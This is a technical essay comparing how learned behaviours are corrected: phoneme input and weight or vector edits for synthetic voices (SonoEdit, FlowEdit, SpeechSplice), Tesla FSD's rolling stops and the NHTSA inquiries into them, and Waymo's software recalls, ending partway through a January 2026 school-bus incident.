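Several commercial voices accept phonemes. According to Microsoft's *Pronunciation with SSML*, customers can tag a single word with its phonemes or upload a lexicon file for many words. Microsoft's DragonV2.1, a newer voice that imitates a speaker from a sample, supports both. ElevenLabs' support for phonemes depends on the model. Its *Pronunciation dictionaries* says that phoneme entries work with four named models and that the others use their default pronunciation. An ElevenLabs developer guide with the same title names only two models, one of which is not among those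 four, and says the others will "silently skip the word". It also says that phoneme entries work only for English, and recommends an alias, a respelling in ordinary letters, for other languages.

### Finding where a network stores a pronunciation

If a synthetic voice accepts only letters as input, a developer can try to change what the network has learned about one word. *SonoEdit* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, January 2026) does this by weight editing, a small computed change to a trained network's parameters.

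Orpheus, the main text-to-speech system in the SonoEdit experiments, uses a language model with 28 layers to turn text into acoustic tokens, and a separate decoder turns the tokens into audio. Seven tokens represent each short slice of sound. The first carries most of the information about which speech sound it is, and the other six add details such as pitch. SonoEdit changes the language model so that it produces different first tokens for the mispronounced word.

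To find the right layers, the researchers used *causal tracing*. They ran the model on a text and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They then added noise to the input, which makes the correct token c\* less probable, and restored the recorded activations at one layer ℓ. The layer's score is the probability that this recovers:

Impact(ℓ) = P(c\* | noise, with layer ℓ restored) − P(c\* | noise)

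A high score means that the information needed for the pronunciation passes through that layer. The average was 0.71 for layers 15 to 21, 0.48 for the last seven layers, 0.35 for layers 8 to 14 and 0.14 for the first seven. (Another passage in the paper gives the best layers as 16 to 22.) Trial edits produced the same ranking. The error rate on the target words was 2.8 per cent after edits to layers 15 to 21, 6.5 per cent after edits to the last seven, 18.7 per cent for layers 8 to 14 and 41.2 per cent for the first seven.

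### Changing one output and leaving the others alone

Within a layer, a matrix W multiplies an incoming vector k, called a key, to give the output Wk. Let k\* be the key at the mispronounced word and v\* the output that would lead to the right token. The edit is a matrix ΔW such that

(W + ΔW) k\* = v\*

Many matrices satisfy this, and most of them would also change other words. Singh and colleagues therefore collect keys from a sample of ordinary speech, make them the columns of a matrix K₀, and require that

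ΔW K₀ = 0

They find the main directions in which the ordinary keys lie, put these in the columns of a matrix U, and compute P = I − UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes the part that lies in those directions and leaves the part in the *null space*, the directions that ordinary speech hardly uses.

Let q = Pk\* be the part of the word's key in the null space, and r = v\* − Wk\* the error in its output. Now try a change of the form ΔW = aqᵀ, where a is a column of numbers still to be found. For an ordinary key k₀, qᵀk₀ = k\*ᵀPk₀ = 0, so its output stays the same. For the mispronounced word, qᵀk\* = qᵀq, so the output changes by a(qᵀq). This has to equal r, which gives a = r / (qᵀq) and

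ΔW = r qᵀ / (qᵀq)

Of all the matrices that meet both conditions, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. A computer can calculate it directly, without training.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every output equals its key. Ordinary speech uses only the key (1, 0). A name has the key k\* = (2, 1), and its output should be (1, 3), so the error is r = (−1, 2). P removes the first coordinate, so q = (0, 1) and qᵀq = 1. ΔW then has the rows (0, −1) and (0, 2), and the edited matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 3). Without the constraint, the edit would use k\* instead of q, and ΔW would have the rows (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.8, 0.4).

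| Key | Output before | Output after an unconstrained edit | Output after a null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| The name: (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| A word unlike any in the sample: (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (0, 3) |

Both edits correct the name, but only the null-space edit leaves ordinary speech unchanged. It also changes the last word more than the unconstrained edit does, because the whole correction goes into a direction that the sample did not use. The protection therefore depends on the sample, which SonoEdit took from LibriTTS, a set of English audiobooks. The mathematics does not guarantee that names or sentences very different from those in the sample will stay unchanged.

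The edit can also become very large. If the name's key were (2, 0.1), it would lie almost entirely in the direction of ordinary speech. ΔW would then need entries of −10 and 29 to produce the same output, and any other word whose key had even a slight component in the second direction would change noticeably.

### SonoEdit's accuracy and side effects

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten sentences for each of 300 names in six languages. Orpheus mispronounced most of the names. The researchers compared the method with LoRA, ROME (a method for editing facts in language models) and retraining all the parameters.

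| Method | Error rate on the target names (%) | Error rate on other speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.4 | 3.12 |
| Retraining all parameters | 2.1 | 18.45 |
| LoRA | 4.5 | 5.12 |
| ROME | 8.2 | 12.30 |
| SonoEdit without the null-space constraint | 2.5 | 9.84 |
| SonoEdit | 2.8 | 3.15 |

The constraint barely reduced accuracy on the names and prevented nearly all the damage elsewhere. The speaker's voice also stayed almost the same, with a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1.

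Human judgements were less favourable than the automatic scores. Three raters accepted 42 per cent of the words before the edit, although the researchers had chosen names that the voice usually got wrong. They accepted 91 per cent after the edit, so by their standard SonoEdit removed about 84 per cent of the errors.

An edit takes seconds once P is available, but someone first has to supply the right pronunciation. The researchers got it from recordings of native speakers or from a second voice that accepts phonemes, so a person often still had to write a phonetic transcription. They acknowledge that many edits might use up the null space.

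In June 2026 three of the five authors published *FlowEdit* (Singh, Singh and Mathur, 2026), which stores corrections outside the network, giving interference between accumulated edits as a reason. The method starts from a recording of the correct pronunciation. In about 15 seconds, a search finds a vector that makes the output match the recording when added to the word's text vector. The system stores this vector and retrieves it whenever a similar word comes up. On 312 names, the share of wrong phonemes fell from 42.5 to 3.1 per cent, with no change on ordinary speech. Corrections also carried over to possessives and compounds, where 8.4 per cent of phonemes were wrong, against 36.4 per cent with a lexicon, though a lexicon with rules for endings would presumably have done better.

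The published retrieval formula cannot be exactly what the team ran. It divides the similarity between two words, which is at most 1, by 32 and then subtracts a threshold of about 5. This would almost entirely suppress every correction, including the right one.

### Replacing a word's vectors inside the voice

*SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for correcting pronunciation in voices that have an encoder and a decoder, without changing their parameters or the text they are supposed to read. The encoder turns the text into a sequence of vectors, called hidden states, with one for each word or piece of a word. The decoder generates speech from these vectors through cross-attention.

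The user supplies the sentence twice, once as normal and once with a spelling of the problem word that the voice reads correctly. In Japanese this can be katakana, a script that shows the sounds, in place of a character with several readings. The encoder processes both versions. The program then cuts the word's vectors out of the respelled version and puts them into the normal one:

new row = (normal vectors before the word, respelled vectors for the word, normal vectors after it)

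The decoder generates speech from the new row, which replaces an intermediate representation for one input but is not human-specified. No one could write the vectors by hand, so the user obtains them from a spelling that the system already pronounces correctly.

Kurihara and colleagues tried this on ten public voices, in 17 combinations of voice and language. For each, they counted in how many of 300 sentence pairs the splice brought the word's phonemes closer to the intended ones. It did so in 42 to 65 per cent of pairs for the five voices with cross-attention, and in 3 to 27 per cent for five decoder-only voices, which process text and speech as a single sequence.

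The likely reason is that the splice came too late. In a decoder-only voice, every layer uses the text while generating speech, and the researchers replaced the vectors just before the last layer, after all the earlier layers had worked with the old word. Splicing at an earlier layer raised the best figures to about 50 per cent in four of the five voices. It did not help in the fifth, Qwen3-TTS, and the researchers have no rule for choosing the layer in advance. The method also fails when a voice converts both spellings to the same input tokens, as the English-only SpeechT5 did with every Japanese and Chinese pair.

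The listening test used T5Gemma-TTS, one of the voices with cross-attention. Native speakers heard a normal and a spliced clip in random order and chose which one said a displayed word, or answered "neither". With 500 judgements per language, they chose the spliced clip 99.4 per cent of the time in English, 98.6 in Japanese and 100 in Chinese. Other listeners rated the naturalness of spliced and normal speech, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

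These figures are for an easier task than correcting a mispronunciation. In the main test, the splice replaced one name with another, so the normal clip said a different name. Only an additional set of 50 Japanese words, all of which the voice had misread, tested corrections. Listeners chose the spliced clip in 493 of 500 judgements, again 98.6 per cent. For 12 of the 50 words, though, the researchers had already used an automatic check to confirm that the correction worked. In a separate Japanese test of 160 difficult readings, which were not selected this way, the voice clearly misread 45, and the splice corrected all of them.

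The evidence for English is much weaker. In 300 English pairs with the same spelling but different pronunciations, the share of close matches to the intended phonemes was 1 per cent without the splice and 2 per cent with it. In Japanese, the share rose from 20 to 38 per cent. Kurihara and colleagues used this test to study the mechanism and caution against treating it as a measure of success, but the results provide no evidence that the splice can correct English words.

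It is also unclear how much the splice improves on typing the respelling. To check their scoring program on the 160 Japanese items, the researchers had the same voice speak text that spelled out either the right or the wrong reading. The program detected the expected reading in 317 of 320 clips, so respelling alone would probably have corrected most of the errors.

ROME and a related weight-editing method produced the intended name in none of 300 Japanese sentences when applied to this voice's encoder, while the splice did so in 98.7 per cent. ROME had corrected most names in Orpheus, which suggests that developers need to adapt weight editing to each kind of voice. The researchers did not test SonoEdit itself.

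### Who can make each correction, and how long it lasts

| Route | Who can use it | Work for each word | Does the correction persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon entry in a conventional voice | Anyone who can edit the lexicon and write phonemes | One line | Yes, wherever the word occurs |
| Phonemes in the text of an end-to-end voice | Any user, if the developer trained the voice to accept them | A tag at each occurrence, or one dictionary entry | Yes with a dictionary, as long as the model supports it |
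| SonoEdit | A developer with access to the parameters | A reference pronunciation, seconds of computing and a check for regressions | Yes, until a new model replaces the edited one |
| SpeechSplice | A developer who can run a suitable voice and change its vectors | A respelling that the voice reads correctly | No, the program must repeat the splice for each sentence |

For most users, phoneme input is the closest replacement for the old lexicon. People can read, check and delete the corrections, and the developer has to do the extra training only once. A weight edit suits a developer who has to correct a few important names in a voice that accepts only letters. SpeechSplice could work from a saved list of words and respellings, but that list would be a kind of lexicon, and an alias dictionary can already apply such a list without access to the network.

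A readable entry is also more likely to still work after a model upgrade. The customer can keep the same dictionary file, whereas a developer who replaces an edited model has to recalculate every weight edit. The customer still has to listen to the result, because the new model may ignore the phonemes without reporting an error.

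## Tesla's rolling stops before and after end-to-end driving

At an all-way stop, which is common in the United States, every approach has a stop sign and every driver must come to a complete halt. Many drivers instead make a rolling stop, slowing to walking pace without halting. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat supervises, has also made rolling stops. Tesla's programmers first wrote them into the software deliberately and later removed them. The company then replaced its driving code with an end-to-end network trained on human driving, and had to correct the behaviour again by a different method.

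### A function with a switch

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, describes the original function. Tesla released it in October 2020 to a limited group of customers who were testing FSD. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings.
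2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The car detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. With each condition counted as 1 when true and 0 when false, the function amounts to

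roll = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇

Engineers could correct each condition separately. Lowering the limit in the seventh condition to 25 mph, for example, would have ended rolling stops at junctions with faster roads without affecting other rolling stops. The conditions also help with diagnosis. If a car had rolled towards a cyclist, engineers could have checked whether it had wrongly counted the fifth condition as true. If it had, the fault lay in perception, and rewriting the rule would not have helped.

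Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January it decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars through an over-the-air update, due to begin in early February. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. Disabling the function sets "roll" to 0 for every input, so the change applies at every junction where a car would have used the function and leaves the other driving rules unchanged. In the filing, Tesla reported no tests for side effects, such as more rear-end collisions when a Tesla stops and the driver behind expects it to roll.

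This correction was unusually easy because the behaviour was intentional and had its own switch. If cars had been missing stop signs hidden behind trees, Tesla would have had no single line of code to change. The ten days between the first meeting and the decision also reflect how long Tesla took to decide, which may have been much longer than the programming took.

Tesla promised on its page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that later FSD Beta releases would also leave out the rolling-stop function. An end-to-end driving network has no separate function for rolling stops, but it can still learn to roll through stop signs.

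### Learning from drivers who rarely stop

Version 12 began to reach customers in January 2024. According to its release notes, which Teslarati quotes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ in the software for city streets. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had shown an early version in a live video the previous August. He said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign, slow down for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists.

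In *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Kothari (2023) reports that the car slowed for a stop sign at one junction but drove over the painted stop marking without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, head of the Autopilot software team, was in the car and said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The team had therefore already tried to correct the behaviour, and the correction failed at least once in a short drive, though one junction in an unreleased version isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

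Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes how Tesla chose the clips. According to Teslarati's summary, *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, the network had analysed 10 million clips by the beginning of 2023, and had needed more than a million before it began to perform well. Musk told the staff in Buffalo, New York, who reviewed the footage, to train the network on what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Selecting for good drivers filters out bad ones, but it does little about rolling stops if nearly all good drivers roll too, so Tesla had to select clips of full stops separately. Isaacson also reports that federal officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that don't strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

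A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose a training set has 200,000 clips of stop signs, and drivers halt completely in 0.5 per cent of them, or 1,000. A network that imitates the clips faithfully will stop about that often. If engineers give each full stop a weight of w in training, full stops make up a share of

0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

To bring this to 95 per cent, w has to be about 3,800. The network then learns nearly everything about stop signs from 1,000 clips that are unlikely to be typical. Many drivers will have stopped because another car was crossing, so the network may learn to stop for the car and not for the sign. Filming employees who stop at empty junctions would avoid this, but would require collecting new data for one habit.

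### Later versions at stop signs

The best evidence on later versions comes from October 2025, when Tesla released version 14.1.2 with a driving profile called "Mad Max". EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that within 24 hours people posted videos of cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the speed limit. A week later, Shepardson's *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information about the mode.

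A network can detect a stop sign and still roll past it because the drivers in its training clips did, without anyone at Tesla having chosen this. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that FSD must be breaking the law deliberately because Tesla's cameras can read stop signs, but that does not follow. The videos show that some cars still rolled through stops more than three years after the recall. But people tend to post failures, so the videos don't show how often this happened or whether version 14 did it more than version 12.

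### Questions about red lights and wrong lanes

Earlier that month the regulator had opened a wider investigation, PE25012, covering 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, counts 62 complaints, 14 reports submitted under a federal reporting order and four media reports. They allege that cars using FSD ran red lights, entered opposing lanes, or went straight from turn-only lanes. NHTSA also asks about railway crossings. The letter covers responses to traffic signs in general and names Tesla's "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" as part of the system, but it does not list failing to halt at a stop sign among the violations.

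For each alleged crash, the regulator wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the system perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it did so correctly, whether the result conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Engineers could read these values from a modular system's logs. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) notes that end-to-end systems lack such intermediate outputs, which makes the origin of an error hard to identify.

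Tesla may still be able to answer part of the question. An engineer could check the recordings requested in the letter to see whether the car's central display showed a red light. Even if it did, the driving network might not have used that information to plan the car's path.

The letter also asks for the failure mechanism and for every relevant software change, with the expected or actual reduction in violations from each. Good figures for those reductions would measure the reach of each change. Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026.

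Tesla seems to have made at least one local correction. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and by the time the investigation opened, NHTSA understood that Tesla had taken action there. The action could have been a corrected map or extra training on clips of that junction. A map entry would be quick and easy to check, but it would not help at similar junctions elsewhere.

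### Correction by labelled clips

A Reuters investigation published in the insurance trade journal Carrier Management (2026) describes how Tesla corrects the network. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Hundreds of workers in Utah watch video from customers' cars, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems to engineers. Some teams worked only on school buses. Managers often started projects after a failure appeared in the news or on social media. One such project dealt with railway crossings, and another began when sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch and blinded a camera.

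Two of the former employees said that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others. Office screens displayed the distance between driver interventions, and one former employee said it went "up and down like the stock market". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. If the account is accurate, regressions were a routine part of correcting the system. Each update combined many changes, so the account doesn't establish which correction caused which regression. The distance between interventions could also have fluctuated through noise, even if the system had not changed.

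The Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and they worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly. Before an earlier event at a film studio, labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road markings along the cars' route. Disabling the old rolling-stop function must have taken far less work, but the labellers' tasks were also much harder. A modular system would also need labelled examples to recognise school buses, because changing a setting can't add that ability.

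As of May 2026, the red-light investigation was still active.

### Tesla's argument for the new design

Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 filing, seeks European approval under a procedure for technology that existing rules don't allow. In it, Tesla says that the network learns by imitating safe human driving and plans its path through continuous probabilistic optimisation, which makes it "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

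The wording is stronger than it needs to be. A regulator can require that a car's speed reach zero at a stop line regardless of how the car plans its path, and an inspector can measure whether it does. But Tesla can no longer point to a line of code that guarantees a full stop.

Tesla wants FSD to be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit when this suits the surrounding traffic. This is one of the five exemptions in the filing's summary, none of which concerns stop signs. As with rolling stops, the system does what most drivers do where this differs from the written rule. In 708 European samples where FSD exceeded the limit, it almost never drove faster than the fastest vehicle around it.

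According to the filing, FSD's rate of major collisions in North America was 40 to 69 per cent lower, depending on the type of road, than that of Teslas driven by people with active safety features such as emergency braking. Its rate of minor collisions was 48 to 59 per cent lower. The filing also reports that Tesla's engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision due to its performance. On fixed routes in six European cities, the system passed more than 99 per cent of over 230,000 scenario tests, with no safety-critical events.

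Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch FSD on when driving is easy and take over when it is not, so Tesla describes the differences as observational associations, not causal estimates. The fixed routes only partly address this. A person was also supervising FSD, so the collision rates are for the driver and FSD together.

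Reuters found serious faults in a different set of Tesla figures, the ones behind its US claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national count that included milder crashes. When similar crashes were compared, the factor fell to about three. The European filing compares Teslas with other Teslas, which avoids another of Reuters' objections, that Tesla's cars are much newer than the average American car. It still has the problem that drivers choose when to use FSD.

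The collision figures measure average safety. Even if FSD caused the whole reduction, they wouldn't show how much work it takes to correct a single fault, such as whatever caused the roughly 77 failures in 6,974 roundabout tests on the fixed routes.

### What a person can still set

Owners can still choose a driving profile, but a current profile changes several behaviours together, whereas the old profile settings included a separate option for rolling stops. According to the release notes for version 14.1.2, which EVXL quotes, the car drives faster and changes lanes more often in the "Mad Max" profile than in "Hurry", and profiles now affect behaviour more strongly. An owner who wants full stops can try a calmer profile, but the videos do not establish that the profile caused the rolling, since nobody filmed the same junctions in each mode.

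According to the notes, a more assertive profile also has a higher maximum speed. People can read and change that number, so it is a correction point of the old kind. It might help with the complaint in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, based on three videos, that the regulator began to assess in October 2026. If the allegation is right, Tesla could in principle impose a lower maximum in active school zones, provided the car can identify them. A maximum speed can't produce a full stop at a sign unless another part of the system recognises the stop line and sets the maximum to zero there.

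Tesla could add such a check after the network, much as Waymo uses detected objects to check planned paths. It would then have to write and maintain a rule for stop signs again, including an exception for when a police officer waves the car through. Tesla can also restrict where its robotaxis drive, as it has in Austin, but this only keeps them away from untested junctions and doesn't correct the network.

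### Looking for correction points inside the network

Researchers have also begun to look for parts of a driving network that they can change directly, as SonoEdit did for synthetic voices. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe the usual alternative as repeated data selection and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses". They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents the activations in one layer as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features.

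This is useful because a single number in a layer usually takes part in several unrelated patterns. Changing the number would affect all of them. Let v be the list of activations. The autoencoder's encoder E turns v into a list s, with one entry for each feature, such that

v ≈ Ds

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E and D to make the average of

‖v − D E(v)‖²

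as small as possible. In the version that Motzkus and Bernhard chose, the encoder may keep only the k largest entries of s and must set the rest to zero, which makes the list *sparse*.

Suppose a layer has three numbers, k is 2, and the autoencoder has learned four features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). For v = (2, 3, 4), the only exact description with two features is 2 times the first plus 5 times the fourth. Suppose the first means "car ahead" and the fourth means "next lane free". No single number in v stands for the free lane, because that feature is spread over the second and third numbers. With the autoencoder, a person can set the fourth feature to zero and pass (2, 0, 0) to the rest of the network, which removes "next lane free" and keeps "car ahead".

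The features come from training, and people try to name them afterwards, so this layer is not human-specified. Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes in which each feature was most active. They found several features for a vehicle ahead, which differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. They also found one for yellow road markings at left turns. They caution that not every feature has a clear meaning.

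The main experiments used GTRS, a model that scores many candidate paths and selects the best. Separate outputs predict how well each path will do on progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. The researchers put an autoencoder with 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once, just before these outputs. To measure the influence of feature i on output f, they replaced the feature's value with its average over the data and computed

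influence = average of |f(s) − f(s with entry i at its average)|

One "car ahead" feature influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a close vehicle in front often means a junction. Suppressing a clearly named feature can therefore change behaviour that its name does not suggest.

To correct the model without retraining it, the researchers set three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also had a strong influence. They did not choose any of the three for a named meaning. They tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded driving, where higher scores are better.

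| Measure | With the autoencoder | With three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The improvement is smaller than the table suggests. Adding the autoencoder had itself lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the gain over the original model is 0.069, not 0.096. Some of this gain may have little to do with the choice of features, since inserting a larger autoencoder, with 1,024 features, raised the score to 0.552 before any were set to zero.

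The result is also very broad for a targeted correction. The model became more cautious in general, made somewhat less progress and improved on most other measures. This may be a good trade, but it goes beyond removing one fault. Traffic-light compliance was already almost perfect, so the test could not show whether the method corrects traffic-light violations, and none of the reported measures concerns stop signs. To correct a rolling stop this way, engineers would have to find a feature that is active when the car is about to roll past a stop sign, but not when it creeps forward to see around a parked van.

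## Waymo's software recalls from 2024 to 2026

Unlike Tesla, Waymo has kept a layer of named objects beside its learned driving models. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and Waymo owns all the cars. When Waymo decides its software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA, often after updating the whole fleet.

The recall reports give dates, the number of cars, a description of the fault and a remedy, which makes them a good record of what it takes to correct one behaviour. They describe what the software does, such as predicting other road users' movements, but do not identify the layer that engineers changed, so any statement below about the layer is an inference.

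### Waymo's design and its reasons for it

Waymo says its driving model has two encoders. One quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs embeddings as well as explicit objects and their properties. The other, a slower vision-language model trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A decoder uses both encoders' output to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path. Waymo trains all these parts together, as in an end-to-end system. A separate validation layer checks each path.

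Waymo presents this design as a middle way between "modular spaghetti" and a single network that goes from pixels to steering. It finds the modular approach hard to maintain and objects that brittle human assumptions determine which information matters. It rejects the single network as a black box whose decisions are hard to understand. Waymo gives this second objection as its reason for the validation layer, which tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws and can block them.

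Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's in-car software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company tried purely end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since strict standards favour a company with years of testing. Waymo's two posts do not report a test comparing end-to-end systems with its own design.

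The validation layer looks like a good correction point. Let p be a proposed path and o the list of objects and road elements. The car follows p only if

R(p, o) = 1 for every rule R

An engineer can change what the car may do by adding a rule, regardless of what the embeddings contain. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based", so some of its checks may be learned. But a rule can only reject a path, and the rest of the system still has to find a better one. A rule also relies on the list o, so if o wrongly shows a school bus with its red lights off, a rule about red lights won't stop the car.

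### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed for 672 cars, lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

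Waymo does not define the damage score. The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car brakes for a pole but not for a plastic bag. If so, it is a human-specified value that an engineer could have found in the car's logs. The logs would not have contained such a score if the system had passed only embeddings to its planner.

The collision required all four conditions, so removing any one would have prevented it. Waymo worked on two of them. On the day of the collision, it began producing map updates to put a hard edge between poles and the driveable surface. Between 29 May and 3 June, it also installed software that improved the response to poles and similar permanent objects. By 6 June, 16 days after the collision, every car had both the map and software updates.

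Each road edge added to the map protects only one pole. The software update can also help with poles missing from the map, but it is more likely to have side effects. If engineers raised the damage score for everything shaped like a pole, cars might start braking for tall weeds. Waymo says it validated the update but gives no results. It also doesn't say whether engineers retrained the part that assigns the score or changed how the planner uses it.

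### Gates and chains

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a slower correction, which covered 1,212 cars. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, injuring no one. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024. The company released a series of improvements, the last of which reached the whole fleet on 26 December.

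According to the report, the system sometimes detected barriers incorrectly and sometimes responded to them incorrectly. That alone would make the problem harder to correct than the one behind the pole collision. A map is also less useful here, because it can show that a road has a gate but not whether the gate is currently shut. Waymo states that the final release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while cars were still receiving that release.

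### A new predictor and an old priority

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Other traffic generally has to wait until the bus withdraws the arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

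Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars. The software had long included features to keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road.

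Let b = 1 while a school bus has its lights flashing or its arm out, and let m = 1 when the system judges that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The old behaviour was then roughly

drive on if m = 1

This is wrong whenever b is also 1, as it was before August, but the new predictor made that combination more common. To use invented numbers, suppose the fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week. If the old predictor set m to 1 once in every 100,000 encounters, the fleet would commit a violation about every ten weeks. If the new one did so once in every 1,000, the fleet would commit ten a week, even though nobody had changed the priority feature. Controlled experiments have also produced errors of this kind, where changing one component causes errors in another.

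Waymo could have gone back to the old predictor, but would have lost whatever the new one did better. It could have retrained the new predictor on school buses, which might have lowered the number of violations without ending them. The remedy in the report is that the car no longer puts clearing the road ahead of staying still for an active school bus. In the same notation, this is

drive on if m = 1 and b = 0

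The new condition holds no matter how often the predictor gets m wrong. The correction is very local, since it affects only encounters with active school buses.

Waymo does not call the priority feature a written rule, and it could instead be a preference that the network learned from rewards in training. The speed of the correction suggests that engineers changed something small and explicit. They found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses the cars had passed. On 30 October a safety committee decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November, and all the cars had it by 17 November. Finding the cause and deciding on a fix took 38 of the 56 days between the first known violation and the end of the rollout, and installing the update took 12.

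Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. It knew of no collisions.

### Violations after the hotfix

On 17 November Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had fixed the problem. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), the district issued Waymo's 20th citation of the school year on 1 December. In its report, filed nine days later, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. If both counts are right, at least eight of the 20 in Austin had some other cause, and the new condition addressed at most 60 per cent of them. Waymo also made other changes to behaviour around school buses in the hotfix release, which suggests that its engineers knew of further problems.

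Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district wrote that the updates "are clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The district asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin while children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

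The hotfix could not have removed the cause of the best-documented later violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent Waymo's remote human assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

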